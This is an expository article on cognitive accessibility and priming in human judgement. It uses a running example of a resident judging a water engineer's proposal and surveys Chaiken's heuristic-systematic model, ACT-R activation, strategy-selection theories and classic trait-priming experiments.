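# Cognitive accessibility and the choice of judgement heuristics

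## What accessibility, priming and heuristics are

Cognitive accessibility is how readily something in memory comes to mind and gets used. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, first in perception and later in judgements about people. A judgement heuristic is a simple learned rule, such as "experts are right", for reaching a conclusion without going through all the evidence. People hold many such rules, and several often fit the same situation. The rule a person uses may depend on which ideas were recently or frequently active in their mind.

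Suppose a resident has five minutes before a town meeting to read a six-page message in which a water engineer argues that the town should replace its pipes this year. She can't finish it in time, but she could judge the argument by the author's profession ("experts are right") or by its length ("long messages are strong").

Both rules lead her to agree, so we can't tell from her vote which one she used. To find out, someone would have to show her a one-page note from the engineer, or six pages from a neighbour with no training. Most research on the subject has this problem, because an experimenter can observe the judgement but has to infer the rule.

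### Rules, cues and careful reading

The standard account of such rules comes from the social psychologist Shelly Chaiken, who began developing it in her dissertation in the 1970s. In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe heuristics as if–then associations that people learn through repeated experience. For example, people who have found that experts are usually right come to infer "if expert, then correct".

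Every heuristic needs an input, which psychologists call a cue. For "experts are right" the cue is the engineer's title, and for "long messages are strong" it is the page count. If the rest of the audience is nodding along, the resident could also use "consensus implies correctness". Without the engineer's signature, the resident can't apply the expert rule, however much they believe in it.

Going by cues and rules in this way is heuristic processing. Systematic processing would mean reading all six pages, checking the leak figures and asking why the engineer picked this year, which takes time and motivation. In Chaiken's model, how thoroughly a person processes information depends on their sufficiency threshold, the confidence they want before settling on a judgement. The resident stops at the engineer's title if it gives her enough confidence. She will probably want more confidence if the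 workmen are going to dig up her own street, and will then read on if she can.

The two kinds of processing can also happen at the same time. Chaiken and Ledgerwood report that when a message is ambiguous, a trusted source can bias even a careful reader's thoughts about its content. So a resident who reads all six pages may still interpret them differently because they know who wrote them.

Hurry explains why she would use a rule but not which one she would choose, which motive might explain. Chaiken and Ledgerwood suggest that people defending a cherished position pick the rule that protects it: "experts know best" when the expert agrees with them, and distrust of outsiders when the expert doesn't. Accessibility is a different explanation, and it could apply even to a resident with no stake in the pipes.

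### What is in memory and what comes to mind

A construct is a concept in memory, such as "expert", "thorough" or "long-winded", that a person can use to interpret something. A reader can interpret the same six pages as thorough or as long-winded, because their content is consistent with both.

The resident can use a construct or a rule only if it is available, meaning that she has it in memory. Someone who never learned to link length with strength has no such rule to use. But people can't always retrieve what they have in memory, as Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) showed in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. They had people learn lists of 12, 24 or 48 words that belonged to named categories, then tested recall with or without the category names as reminders. People recalled more words when they were given the category names, and the advantage grew with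 the length of the list. Many of the words that the other participants failed to recall must therefore still have been in memory. Koriat (2000) gives an everyday example in which you can't recall an acquaintance's name now, but you recall it later or recognise it in a list.

Accessibility is how readily a stored construct or rule comes to mind and gets used. In *Motivation in Mental Accessibility*, Eitam and Higgins explain the original idea by how much outside stimulation a representation needs to go from latent to active. If "experts are right" is highly accessible to the resident, a job title in the signature line may be enough to trigger it. If it is barely accessible, she might need a neighbour to mention that the author is an engineer.

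Some of this readiness is lasting. Ewoldsen and Rhodes, in *Media Priming and Accessibility*, give the example of a colleague asking you about a theory. If you work with the theory every day, it comes to mind at once. If you last discussed it thirty years ago, it probably won't, unless its author emailed you a few minutes earlier. Frequent use creates chronic accessibility, which can fade with disuse, while the email makes the theory more accessible only temporarily. A laboratory technician who takes specialists' word all day may habitually apply the rule "experts are right" at the town meeting, and a teacher who has spent twenty years rewarding long essays may apply the rule about length.

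To influence a judgement, an accessible idea must also be applicable. Eitam and Higgins define applicability as the overlap between the features of a representation and those of the thing a person is judging. "Expert" fits a water engineer writing about pipes much better than it fits the same engineer writing about school meals.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood use "applicability" more loosely for heuristics, so that a rule can count as applicable because a person believes it is reliable. It seems better to use the term only for the match between the rule and the case, and to call the person's trust in the rule perceived reliability. The resident might see that the author is an expert and still ignore the rule because the last two engineers the town listened to were wrong.

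### Priming

Priming temporarily raises a concept's accessibility. In a typical experiment, as Eitam and Higgins describe it, people first meet a word, picture or other stimulus that activates a concept. The experimenter makes sure that they process it but gives no hint that it might be useful later. They then do the main task, and the experimenter looks for a change in how they interpret things, what they think about or what they do.

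Suppose the resident spent the afternoon on a crossword whose answers included "surgeon", "professor" and "diploma". The crossword would be a concept prime, because it would make the construct "expert" more accessible. A quiz that she kept winning by copying the specialist's answer would be closer to a rule prime, because she would have practised the whole inference from "an expert says so" to "it is true".

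The crossword can prime the resident even if she is aware of it. Molden (2014), in *Understanding Priming Effects in Social Psychology*, points out that in many, perhaps most, such studies people are conscious of the prime but not of its possible influence on their later response. When they do notice that influence, the effect often disappears and sometimes reverses, so a resident who suspected the crossword was influencing her might judge the engineer more harshly than if she had never picked it up. Psychologists call a shift towards the primed idea assimilation and a shift away from it contrast.

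When Molden wrote, failed replications had set off a dispute over which priming effects to believe. Part of the trouble is that "priming" covers very different findings, from a changed impression of a stranger to a change in one's own behaviour. Neither the doubts about one kind of priming nor the evidence for it automatically apply to another.

### The availability heuristic and ease of recall

"Availability" also has a quite different meaning in the study of judgement. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, used the term "availability heuristic" for judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But words that start with K are much easier to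 think of than words with K in the middle, and 105 of the 152 people judged first place more common for most of the letters.

Tversky and Kahneman warned in a footnote that they were not using "availability" in Tulving and Pearlstone's sense. What Tversky and Kahneman call availability is closer to what memory researchers call accessibility. This mismatch is confusing, and later usage hasn't made the terms clearer. Menon and Raghubir (2003), in *Ease-of-Retrieval as an Automatic Input in Judgments*, use "ease-of-retrieval" and "accessibility-as-information" as two names for one hypothesis.

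If the resident wonders how often water engineers get things wrong, and two burst mains come to mind at once, she may conclude that it happens a lot. She has then used the availability heuristic, with ease of recall as the cue. When the rule "experts are right" is accessible, by contrast, it comes to mind and she applies it, without needing to estimate how often anything happens or notice that anything felt easy.

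The difficulty of recalling examples can even push a person's judgement in the opposite direction from the examples themselves. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, asked forty women at a German university to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness on a ten-point scale. Six examples were fairly easy to find and twelve were hard. Women who described six assertive episodes gave themselves an average rating of 6.3, compared with 5.2 for those who described twelve. The pattern reversed for unassertive episodes, with averages of 5.2 after six and 6.2 after twelve. Describing more assertive episodes therefore went with lower ratings, presumably because the women took the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that there weren't many. The groups were small and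 the result fell just short of conventional statistical significance, but the same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 158 students.

This matters for priming because a prime affects both what comes to mind and how easily it comes, as Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (2002) point out in *Accessibility Revisited*. They give the example of a survey that asked students how often they went on dates and how satisfied they were with life. The two answers were almost unrelated when the satisfaction question came first (a correlation of −.12), but the correlation was .66 when the dating question came first. The usual explanation is that the dating question left students with their love lives in mind when they judged their lives as a whole. But they would also have found it easy to think of their love lives, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

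The survey also does not show that the students switched to a new rule. They may have used the same rule in both versions, judging their lives by whatever came to mind, but had different things come to mind.

### How the two lines of research met

The idea of accessibility goes back to Jerome Bruner's 1957 article on perceptual readiness. Bruner treated perception as sorting what people sense into categories held in memory. The more accessible a category is, the less input people need before they use it. An example from 1958 shows how this sorting can distort memory. An observer sees a Black man of average size on a park bench during his lunch break, classes him as lazy, and later remembers a big man who sprawled in the park all day.

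In *Category Accessibility and Impression Formation*, Higgins, Rholes and Jones (1977) tested Bruner's idea with a priming experiment and found that trait words affected people's impressions of a stranger only if the words fitted the stranger. They studied how people interpret a person and did not examine rules for deciding whom to believe.

Chaiken's work began with persuasion. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message* (Chaiken, 1980) already described heuristics as general rules that people develop from past experience. The article uses "accessible" to describe information, such as the identity of the source, that readers can take in more easily than the arguments. The theory did not yet include how readily the rule itself came to mind.

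That changed after Chaiken arrived at New York University in 1985, according to *Shelly Chaiken*, a profile by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). Her colleagues there included Tory Higgins and John Bargh, who both worked on accessibility, and she recalls that hallway conversations kept turning to the basic principles of social cognition. She had always thought of heuristics as simple rules that people probably keep in memory. If so, they should differ in availability, accessibility and perceived reliability, as other knowledge in memory does. Chaiken and her collaborators had added this idea to the model by 1989. It implies fairly directly that people should use a rule more when it has been primed, provided that it fits the case and they trust it.

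Extending priming from constructs to rules is a bigger step than it looks, though. Priming a construct such as "reckless" makes that label easier to bring to mind. A rule such as "experts are right" has both a condition and a conclusion, and a crossword full of words like "professor" and "surgeon" primes only the condition.

The message to the resident could instead have a vague signature, "technical adviser to the water board". If she agrees with it after doing the crossword, and a neighbour who spent the afternoon gardening does not, two explanations fit her vote equally well. The crossword may have brought the rule about experts to her mind, when she would otherwise have gone by the message's length. Or she may always go by expertise, and the crossword only led her to take a "technical adviser" for an expert.

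An experimenter can separate these possibilities, at least in principle, by making the cues clear and setting them against each other, with one page from someone who is clearly an engineer and six pages from someone who clearly is not. A prime that works only by changing how people read a vague title should then make little difference. If it still makes the title count for more and the length for less, the rule has probably changed, though the prime might just have drawn people's attention to the signature line. Any experiment in which a primed idea shifts a judgement therefore still has to establish whether the prime changed the rule or only how people read the case.

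## Theories of how an active concept could select a rule

Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model lists the conditions a person needs to use a judgement rule. A prime such as the resident's crossword could affect more than one of these conditions, and so might change which rule she uses.

### What has to happen before a rule decides a judgement

The resident can use the rule "experts are right" to judge the pipe plan only if she has the rule in memory, thinks of it while reading, notices the engineer's title and trusts the rule on questions about pipes.

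Chaiken and Ledgerwood treat accessibility and trust as both necessary, so more of one shouldn't make up for a lack of the other. Priming the rule should therefore have no effect on a resident who thinks engineers recommend new pipes whatever the leak figures are, and very little on a technician who already thinks of the rule whenever they see a title. It should most affect people who trust the rule but seldom think of it.

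Once the rule has given the resident an answer, she still has to decide whether it is good enough. Under the model's least effort principle, people prefer the way of reaching a judgement that takes less effort, other things being equal. Under its sufficiency principle, they put in more effort as long as their actual confidence is below the sufficiency threshold and they are able to continue.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the resident starts out 30% confident in her view of the plan and wants to be 60% confident before she votes. The engineer's title raises her confidence to 65%, so she stops there. If the workmen are going to dig up her own street, she may want 85%. The title then leaves her 20 points short, so she starts reading the leak figures. She would also start reading them if a friend had lowered her confidence to 10% beforehand, because the title would then raise it only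 to 45%, still below 60%. If the meeting begins before she has closed the gap, she has to vote with less confidence than she wanted.

If the resident then reads the figures carefully and they plainly contradict the engineer, they may override the answer she got from the engineer's title, an effect that Chaiken and her colleagues call attenuation. Figures that support the engineer may add to her agreement. Chaiken, Liberman and Eagly acknowledged in 1989 that most experiments up to then had found attenuation. So a prime could change the rule that first comes to the resident's mind without affecting her vote, because she goes on to read the figures.

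The model is much less specific about what happens when two rules meet all the conditions. A natural guess is that the more accessible rule comes to mind first, and that people don't use the other if the first gives them enough confidence. Accessibility would then have the most effect on people who don't need much confidence. A resident with a high threshold would go on to the length rule and then to the figures, so the rule she started with would matter less.

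But high stakes could have the opposite effect too. Chaiken and her colleagues also proposed in 1989 that personal relevance makes applicable heuristics more accessible, or makes people search harder for cues. If so, a resident whose own street is at stake may read more of the message and be quicker to think of "experts are right".

### Four routes from a prime to a judgement

A prime could influence the resident's vote by bringing a rule to mind, changing how she reads the message, activating a goal, or supplying the answer to an easier question. All four could produce the same vote, so this section describes what result would identify each one.

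The most important route here is bringing a rule to mind. Researchers can recognise it by a change in how much weight people give to a cue that everyone interprets in the same way. Suppose unprimed residents rate the engineer's one page 5 out of 10 and the untrained neighbour's six pages 6 out of 10. If the prime makes people judge by expertise instead of length, the engineer's rating should rise and the neighbour's should fall, perhaps to 7 and 4. If both ratings rise by two points, the prime has probably only made people more agreeable.

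It would help to run the same test with an engineer who opposes the new pipes. People who judge by expertise because of the prime should move against the plan, whereas people whom the prime has put in a good mood about public works should not. Having everyone note the author's profession and the number of pages before giving a rating would make it less likely that the prime only drew attention to the signature line.

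The reading route is the oldest theory. According to Molden, the first explanations of trait priming held that the prime activates a representation in memory, which the person then uses to interpret new information. If this is how the crossword affects the resident's view of the "technical adviser", the effect should disappear when the signature is "chartered water engineer" instead.

Varying the clarity of the signature at random is a stronger test than using the vague signature throughout and comparing only the people who later say they took the adviser for an expert. The prime may change who says this, so the primed and unprimed people left in the comparison would differ in other ways.

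Goals could influence the choice of rule without any rule being primed. In Chaiken and Ledgerwood's examples, people who want to get on with someone may use "go along to get along" if they know the other person's opinion, and "moderate judgment minimizes disagreement" if they don't. A story about a harmonious dinner party could thus lead the resident to copy her neighbours' view when she knows it and to take a middling position when she doesn't. This would be hard to explain if the story had simply made one particular rule accessible. The best evidence for the goal route is therefore a single prime that leads people to use different rules depending on which rule serves the goal. Since a goal can also change how much people read, the experimenter would need to measure that too.

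Finally, an active concept could change which question a person answers. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, use the term attribute substitution for this process, in which people faced with a difficult question often answer an easier one. Kahneman, in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, explains it partly by accessibility. Substitution is likely when the answer to the hard question doesn't come readily to mind, a related answer does, and the person fails to notice and correct the swap. If the resident has just opened an infuriating water bill, they may answer "Do I like the water board?" instead of "Should the town replace its pipes this year?" because only the first question has a ready answer.

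Kahneman and Frederick test for substitution by asking one group the hard question and another the suspected easier question, then checking whether the answers correlate. Kahneman and Tversky had already collected such data in 1973, using a short character sketch of a graduate student called Tom W. One group ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each, and a second group ranked them by how similar he was to a typical student of each field. The average rankings correlated at .97. The number of students in a field should affect how likely he is to be in it, but a third group's estimates of those numbers correlated at −.65 with the likelihood rankings.

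For a prime, the corresponding result would be that people's votes follow their opinion of the water board more closely after they have opened a bill than before. The dating question in the happiness survey had this kind of effect. But a correlation alone isn't conclusive, because the easier question may be a reasonable part of the harder one, as people's love lives do affect how satisfied they are with life. It would be more convincing if the vote followed an answer that people agree is irrelevant, and stopped following it once someone pointed out that it was irrelevant.

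These routes aren't entirely separate in theory, since one could describe "experts are right" as a substitution in which "Who wrote this?" replaces "Is this sound?". The useful difference is what the prime supplies. The bill gives the resident an answer that she can transfer to the vote, while a rule prime gives her a way to get one from whatever cue she then finds.

Janiszewski and Wyer distinguish content priming from process priming, which roughly matches the difference between the crossword and the quiz. For a content prime to change which rule people use, activation has to spread from "expert" to the whole inference "if expert, then correct", and this extra step needs its own evidence.

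### How long an idea stays accessible

An experimenter who wants to prime a rule must decide how many times to prime it and how long to wait. Theories of accessibility differ on how these two choices interact.

In *Human Cognition in Its Social Context*, Wyer and Srull set out a general model of how people store and use social information, in which memory contains storage bins. When a person uses a construct, a copy goes on top of the pile in the relevant bin, and a later search starts at the top and takes the first construct that fits. Time alone does not reorder the pile, so the most recently used construct keeps its advantage until the person puts something else on top of it. Frequent use can also help, because it leaves more copies in the pile and a search sometimes misses the top one.

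In *Nature of Priming Effects on Categorization* (1985), Higgins, Bargh and Lombardi proposed a different model, by analogy with a synapse. Each use raises a construct's activation to a maximum, from which it decays, and it decays more slowly after frequent use. People should therefore use the most recently activated construct at first and the more frequently activated one after a delay. This reversal is hard to explain with the bin model without extra assumptions, and they designed their experiment to look for it.

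ACT-R, a theory of cognition that John Anderson and his colleagues implemented as a computer program, gives the same qualitative pattern with an explicit formula. The base-level activation of an item in memory is

$$B = \ln\left(\sum_j t_j^{-d}\right)$$

where *t<sub>j</sub>* is the time since the *j*th use and *d* is the rate of decay, which modellers usually set at 0.5. Each past use contributes an amount that shrinks with time, quickly at first and then more slowly.

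Suppose the resident used rule A ("experts are right") once, 10 seconds ago, and rule B ("long messages are strong") five times, about 400 seconds ago. With *d* at 0.5, the single use of rule A contributes 1/√10, or 0.316. Each use of rule B contributes 1/√400, or 0.05, for a total of 0.25.

| | Rule A: one recent use | Rule B: five older uses |
|---|---|---|
| Sum now | 0.316 | 0.25 |
| Activation now | −1.15 | −1.39 |
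| Sum ten minutes later | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Activation ten minutes later | −3.21 | −1.84 |

Rule A is ahead now, but rule B takes the lead after about six seconds and has about four times rule A's sum after ten minutes. As more time passes, the difference between 10 and 400 seconds matters less, and the ratio of the sums approaches five to one, the ratio of the number of uses. The example illustrates how frequency can overtake recency. It does not come from fitting the formula to priming data, so the six seconds shouldn't guide the choice of delay.

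The full ACT-R equation also has a term for the current context, which raises the activation of items associated with what the person is attending to. An engineer's signature would raise the activation of the rule "experts are right" however long ago the resident last used that rule. So the cue is the input to the rule and also helps bring it to mind.

The formula sums old and recent uses, so it covers both chronic and temporary accessibility. *The Additive Nature of Chronic and Temporary Sources of Construct Accessibility* describes an experiment that combined the two. Some participants had a chronically accessible construct for kindness or shyness, and others did not. All participants were shown either no trait-related words or 80 of them, too briefly to notice, and then read an ambiguous description of someone's behaviour. Chronic accessibility and priming each made their ratings more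 extreme, and the two effects were additive.

This fits the general idea behind the formula better than it fits the formula itself. Because of the logarithm, a prime should raise activation less in someone whose sum is already large. Adding 0.3 to a sum of 0.1 raises activation by 1.39, while adding 0.3 to a sum of 0.6 raises it by only 0.41. The effects on ratings should therefore not simply add, unless ratings rise more steeply at higher levels of activation.

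Smith and DeCoster's connectionist model, which represents knowledge as patterns of connections, also predicts that priming a construct once should make it easier to activate again, even after its accessibility has returned to normal. Other theories have difficulty accounting for such an effect, so DeCoster tested for it in two experiments in *Rapid recovery of accessibility*. The first, which measured the accessibility of attitudes, didn't find it.

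All these models concern constructs or facts, and rules may not behave the same way. In ACT-R, the activation formula applies to declarative memory, which holds facts such as "experts are usually right". Procedures, such as going from seeing a title to agreeing, are stored separately, and the program selects among them by how useful they have been. A heuristic could be stored as either a fact or a procedure. Molden describes work by Eliot Smith and colleagues in the 1980s which suggested that the longer-lasting effects of trait priming depend at least as much on practice at making an inference as on the activated trait. If that also applies to heuristics, an afternoon of copying specialists' answers may affect the resident for longer than an afternoon of exposure to words about specialists.

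### Choosing a rule because it works

Accessibility can't be the whole explanation, since people often use rules that suit the task. Payne, Bettman and Johnson argued in *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993) that people choose a strategy by weighing its accuracy against its effort. They measured effort by breaking each strategy into elementary steps, such as reading a value, comparing two values or adding them. By this measure, checking every argument in six pages takes the resident much more effort than reading a title.

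Both rules take only a moment to apply, so effort alone doesn't determine whether she uses the title or the page count. Her choice would have to depend on how accurate she expects each rule to be. A crossword doesn't change the rules' accuracy or have much effect on the effort they take. On this account, the words she has just filled in should make no difference, except perhaps by saving her the small effort of remembering one of the rules.

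An old objection to this view is that weighing the advantages and disadvantages of every rule before choosing one would take the resident more thinking than the rule saves. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, avoid this problem by proposing that people learn from results. Each strategy has an expectancy, and the chance of picking it is its expectancy divided by the sum of all the expectancies. If "experts are right" has an expectancy of 20 and "long messages are strong" has 10, the resident picks the expert rule two times out of three. If the length rule then earns a payoff of 10, its expectancy rises to 20 and the two rules become equally likely. In their experiments, people judged which of two companies was more creditworthy, and with feedback they moved towards whichever strategy worked better in that environment.

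Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, add that people learn to predict how well a strategy will do from the features of a problem, which lets them choose sensibly in unfamiliar cases. The resident may have learned that titles are a good guide in technical disputes and a poor one in disputes about money, and the dispute over the pipe plan is partly technical and partly about money. A prime could then affect her choice of rule by changing which features she noticed.

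Learned success and accessibility lead to different predictions when a rule has been used often but without success. Suppose the resident relies on a specialist five times in a quiz and is wrong every time. Her five uses raise the activation of "experts are right" in the ACT-R formula, which has no term for whether the answer was correct. In Rieskamp and Otto's theory, the failures give her no reason to use the rule again. If she relied on the engineer more after the five failures, that would be good evidence for accessibility.

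The same comparison shows a problem with the original quiz, in which the resident kept winning by copying the specialist. She practised the inference but also learned that it worked. If she then trusts the engineer, the reason could be that the inference has become more accessible or that she now thinks more highly of experts. Removing feedback from the quiz would largely rule out the second explanation. Researchers could also ask people how reliable they think the rule is, although the question might itself prime the rule.

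Marewski and Schooler (2011) take an intermediate position in *Cognitive Niches*, arguing that memory and the environment together limit which strategies a person can use. For example, when asked which of two cities is larger, someone who has heard of only one can pick that one. Someone who has heard of both can't do that, but may be able to go by which name comes to mind faster, or by facts they remember about each. Often only a few strategies are usable, so the person has little left to decide by weighing benefits and drawbacks or through learning.

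This makes it harder to separate a change of rule from a change of input. To judge the engineer by past record, the resident has to recall some of it. A prime that reminds her of the 2015 reservoir project would give her the input for this rule, and she might switch to the rule for that reason. Her rule would then have changed even though the prime did not affect how accessible the rule itself was. An experimenter could test for this by giving everybody a written summary of the engineer's past projects. If the prime then has no further effect, it had worked by supplying the facts.

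### One kind of evidence or two

The heuristic-systematic model separates judging by cues from judging by arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject that separation in *Persuasion by a Single Route*. In their "unimodel", people use an if–then belief to get from evidence to a conclusion in both kinds of judgement.

Kruglanski and Thompson give the example of a Dr Smith, an environmental specialist who argues for a ban on freon in household appliances because it destroys the ozone layer. One reader believes that "if something contributes to the thinning of the ozone layer, it should be prohibited". This reader learns from Dr Smith's argument that freon does so, and concludes that it should be banned. Another reader believes that "if an opinion is offered by an expert, it is valid", and reaches the same conclusion because Dr Smith is an expert. Psychologists would traditionally call the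 first reader systematic and the second heuristic, but Kruglanski and Thompson see the same form of reasoning in both.

Kruglanski and Thompson compare cues and arguments to caplets and tablets of the painkiller Tylenol. A given caplet may contain a larger dose than a given tablet, but if the dose is the same, the form shouldn't matter. Likewise, a cue may be shorter, simpler or more relevant than an argument, or may come earlier. Once an experimenter has equalised such differences, motivation and mental capacity should affect cues and arguments in the same way. A ten-page account of an engineer's career should then take as much effort as ten pages of leak figures. They report new experiments consistent with this.

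In their reply, *Is There One Persuasion Process or More?* (1999), Petty, Wheeler and Bizer defended the elaboration likelihood model, the other main theory with two routes to persuasion. They objected that the model had never divided the routes by whether information comes from the source or the message. Kruglanski and Thompson's own summary of the model gives this objection some support, because in it an attractive person advertising a beauty product may be a simple cue for one viewer and evidence that the product works for a more thoughtful viewer. Chaiken, Duckworth and Darke defended the heuristic-systematic model in a similar way in *When Parsimony Fails* (1999). One of that model's standard rules, "argument length equals argument strength", uses a cue from the message itself.

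These replies seem right about the older theories. But if a source can be an argument and a message can supply a cue, the two modes differ only in how people process information, which makes it harder to say why the difference is one of kind and not of amount. Some of the dispute is about where to draw a boundary, and experiments won't settle that part.

The unimodel splits every judgement into a general belief ("if an expert says so, it is true") and a particular fact ("this author is an expert"). Whether or not the model is right about persuasion in general, this split helps distinguish primes that change the rule, by acting on the general belief, from those that change how people interpret the information, by acting on the fact. Kruglanski and Thompson note that people may have to retrieve the general belief from memory, or activate it beyond some threshold, before the fact counts as evidence.

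It follows that a prime could also select among arguments. If the resident has just paid a plumber to clear up after a leak, "if it prevents leaks, it is worth the money" may come to mind, and the engineer's figures on leakage will then convince her more than those on water quality. In 1993 Eagly and Chaiken presented the role of accessibility as a distinctive feature of their account of heuristics. But Kruglanski and Thompson point out that Chaiken and her colleagues also gave accessibility a role in systematic processing, where it affects how people interpret and evaluate arguments. So if priming affects careful readers in an experiment, that doesn't show that they used a shortcut.

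### Whether the idea matters to the person

The theories so far have treated activation as a more or less automatic result of encountering a stimulus. Higgins and Eitam (2014), in *Priming-shmiming*, complain that priming went from a tool for studying the mind to the main focus of attention. They want researchers to go back to asking when and why a stimulated representation becomes active.

In their earlier work on motivation and accessibility, Eitam and Higgins proposed that how active a representation becomes depends on its relevance to the person at that moment. A stimulus can reach a representation without making it active enough to influence anything. The representation may be relevant because it bears on something the person wants, something they can control, or what is true.

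The same crossword could then affect two residents differently. Suppose one has a hospital appointment the next day and has been wondering which doctor to trust, so "surgeon" and "professor" relate to a current concern, while the other has no such concern. Eitam and Higgins would expect the construct "expert" to become more active in the first resident. This differs from the goal route, where the prime itself sets off the goal, because here the person already has the concern, and it determines how much effect the prime has.

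The account could explain why a prime works in one laboratory and fails in another, but it needs careful handling because a researcher who infers relevance from the result can explain any failure by saying the prime wasn't relevant enough. To test the account properly, researchers would have to set or measure relevance beforehand, then check how active the construct is before asking for any judgement. They would also have to rule out the simpler possibility that people pay more attention to words that matter to them and so receive a stronger prime.

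### When the most accessible rule is a good bet

*Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (Anderson and Schooler, 1991) gives a reason to think that a judgement that depends on accessibility need not be a mistake. It looked at how often items recur in the world, using words in *New York Times* headlines, words that adults spoke to children, and the senders of Anderson's email. In each case, an item was more likely to appear on a given day if it had appeared recently or often. The likelihood fell with time along a curve similar to that of human forgetting.

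A memory that made recently and frequently used items easiest to retrieve would therefore tend to have the item a person needs ready. The ACT-R formula builds on this idea by using activation to represent the logarithm of the odds that a person will need an item now. In the worked example, the reversal between rules A and B reflects a change in which rule the resident is more likely to need. A single use of rule A ten seconds ago is a good sign that the resident is doing something that calls for it, but after ten minutes that use is only weak evidence.

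But a rule that the resident is likely to need is not necessarily likely to be right. "Experts are right" may come to mind because many situations involve experts, including ones where the experts were wrong. Following the most accessible rule is reasonable if the rules people use often also tend to be accurate, which is plausible where people get prompt feedback and drop the rules that fail. A laboratory technician who relies on a specialist's diagnosis usually finds out whether it was correct, but someone who votes on water pipes may wait thirty years to learn whether the experts were right.

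It also has to be reasonable to stop looking. In Anderson's analysis, a memory search should end when the chance that the next item will help, multiplied by what it would be worth, is less than the effort of retrieving it. If a second rule has a 10% chance of correcting the resident's vote, and a correct vote would save her £50 in bills, thinking of that rule is worth £5, which justifies a few seconds' thought. Looking for a second rule probably wouldn't be worth the effort when choosing between two brands of washing-up liquid.

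Accessibility is useful when recently used concepts tend to be relevant to the judgement at hand, and an experimental prime breaks that connection. A crossword compiler picks "professor" because the letters fit, so the word's presence in the grid is no evidence of whether the pipe plan calls for expertise. The resident's memory still responds to it as it would to any other recent use. Outside the laboratory, recent use is usually a better guide to relevance, though it can fail when a person moves between settings. The technician's habit of deferring to specialists developed among people whose work others check, and someone who writes to a town meeting may not face such checks.

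Lack of feedback creates a further problem. Each time the resident relies on an engineer's title, the rule becomes a little more accessible, whether or not the engineer was right. After twenty such votes, "experts are right" may come to mind immediately, even though she has no more evidence for it than she had at the first vote.

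## Experiments that prime a concept

In the classic experiments on accessibility, people come across a few trait words in one task. Then, in what they think is a separate study, they read about a stranger whose behaviour fits both a flattering and an unflattering description. The experimenter tests whether the words affect which description people give.

### Why only fitting traits worked

Higgins and colleagues set this pattern in 1977 with 60 Princeton undergraduates. Each student named the background colours of ten slides, holding a word in mind for eight to ten seconds each time. Four of the ten words were traits. The student then read about a man called Donald in what was presented as a study of reading comprehension. Donald had climbed Mt. McKinley, driven in a demolition derby and piloted a jet-powered boat without knowing much about boats. He was well aware of his abilities, saw few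 people outside work and rarely changed his mind.

The researchers had deliberately made this paragraph ambiguous. When they asked 30 other students to sum up the risk-taking in one word, 43% chose something like "adventurous" and 43% something like "reckless". Readers split in much the same way over the remaining behaviour, describing it as self-confident or conceited, independent or aloof, and persistent or stubborn.

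Of the ten students who heard the four positive words before describing Donald, seven described him mostly in positive terms and one mostly in negative terms. Among the ten who heard the four negative words, the numbers were reversed. More than half of the trait words the students used were synonyms such as "daring" or "loner", so they weren't just repeating what they had heard.

Another twenty students heard traits that had nothing to do with Donald's behaviour, either pleasant, such as "neat" and "grateful", or unpleasant, such as "clumsy" and "sly". On published norms that run from 0 to 600, the two pleasant sets, related and unrelated, had average likability scores of 416 and 418, and the two unpleasant sets 149 and 152. If the words had worked by putting people in a good or bad mood, the unrelated ones should have worked about as well as the related ones. They didn't, and the slight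 difference between the pleasant and unpleasant unrelated words was in the opposite direction.

The likely reason is that a primed trait can affect how readers interpret a text only if the text describes ambiguous behaviour that the trait could fit. Someone reading about Donald's plan to cross the Atlantic in a sailboat could call it adventurous or reckless, and a word they heard five minutes earlier can influence which they choose. Nothing in the paragraph bears on whether he is neat, so the reader has no behaviour to apply that word to, however active it is in their mind. Schwarz and colleagues state the general principle that people usually interpret new information using the most accessible concept that applies to it, without weighing several interpretations.

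The effect on students' approval of Donald took longer to appear. Those who had heard fitting words rated his desirability, on a scale from −5 to +5, at an average of 0.8 after positive words and 0.3 after negative ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they returned 10 to 14 days later, the averages were 1.0 and −0.8.

Higgins and colleagues suggest that students who had just called Donald "conceited" sensed that this was a little unfair and held back in their first rating, then forgot the reservation but remembered the label. The students may also have forgotten the details faster than the label. When they tried to write the paragraph from memory, they left out 14% of the descriptions on the first day and 23% on the second visit, though the priming words had no reliable effect on what they wrote. Both explanations fit the results, but the evidence for the delayed effect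 is not very strong, because each side of the comparison had only 20 students.

### How often and how recently

In 1979, Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer tested whether more priming has a larger effect and how long the effect lasts. *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* (McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues, 2018) describes their design. Participants underlined three words out of four to make a sentence, so that "hand break his nose" could become "break his nose". They did this 30 or 60 times, and either 20% or 80% of the sentences were hostile, so each participant made 6, 12, 24 or 48 hostile sentences. They read about another man called Donald either immediately, an hour later or a day later. Among other things, this Donald insisted that a waitress replace all the silverware because it was dirty. Participants then rated him from 0 to 10 on traits such as "hostile" and "kind".

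Ratings of hostility rose with the number of hostile sentences and fell as the delay grew. Among people who did 30 sentences and read the story immediately afterwards, those with mostly hostile sentences rated Donald about 3 points more hostile than the others did. There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is this large. The experiment had 96 participants spread over twelve combinations of length, proportion and delay, so this comparison is between two groups of eight people. According to McCarthy and colleagues, Wyer himself has said that the original article may contain a statistical error, and a similar study by the same pair a year later had standard deviations about six times as large. Large replications have since found a far smaller effect.

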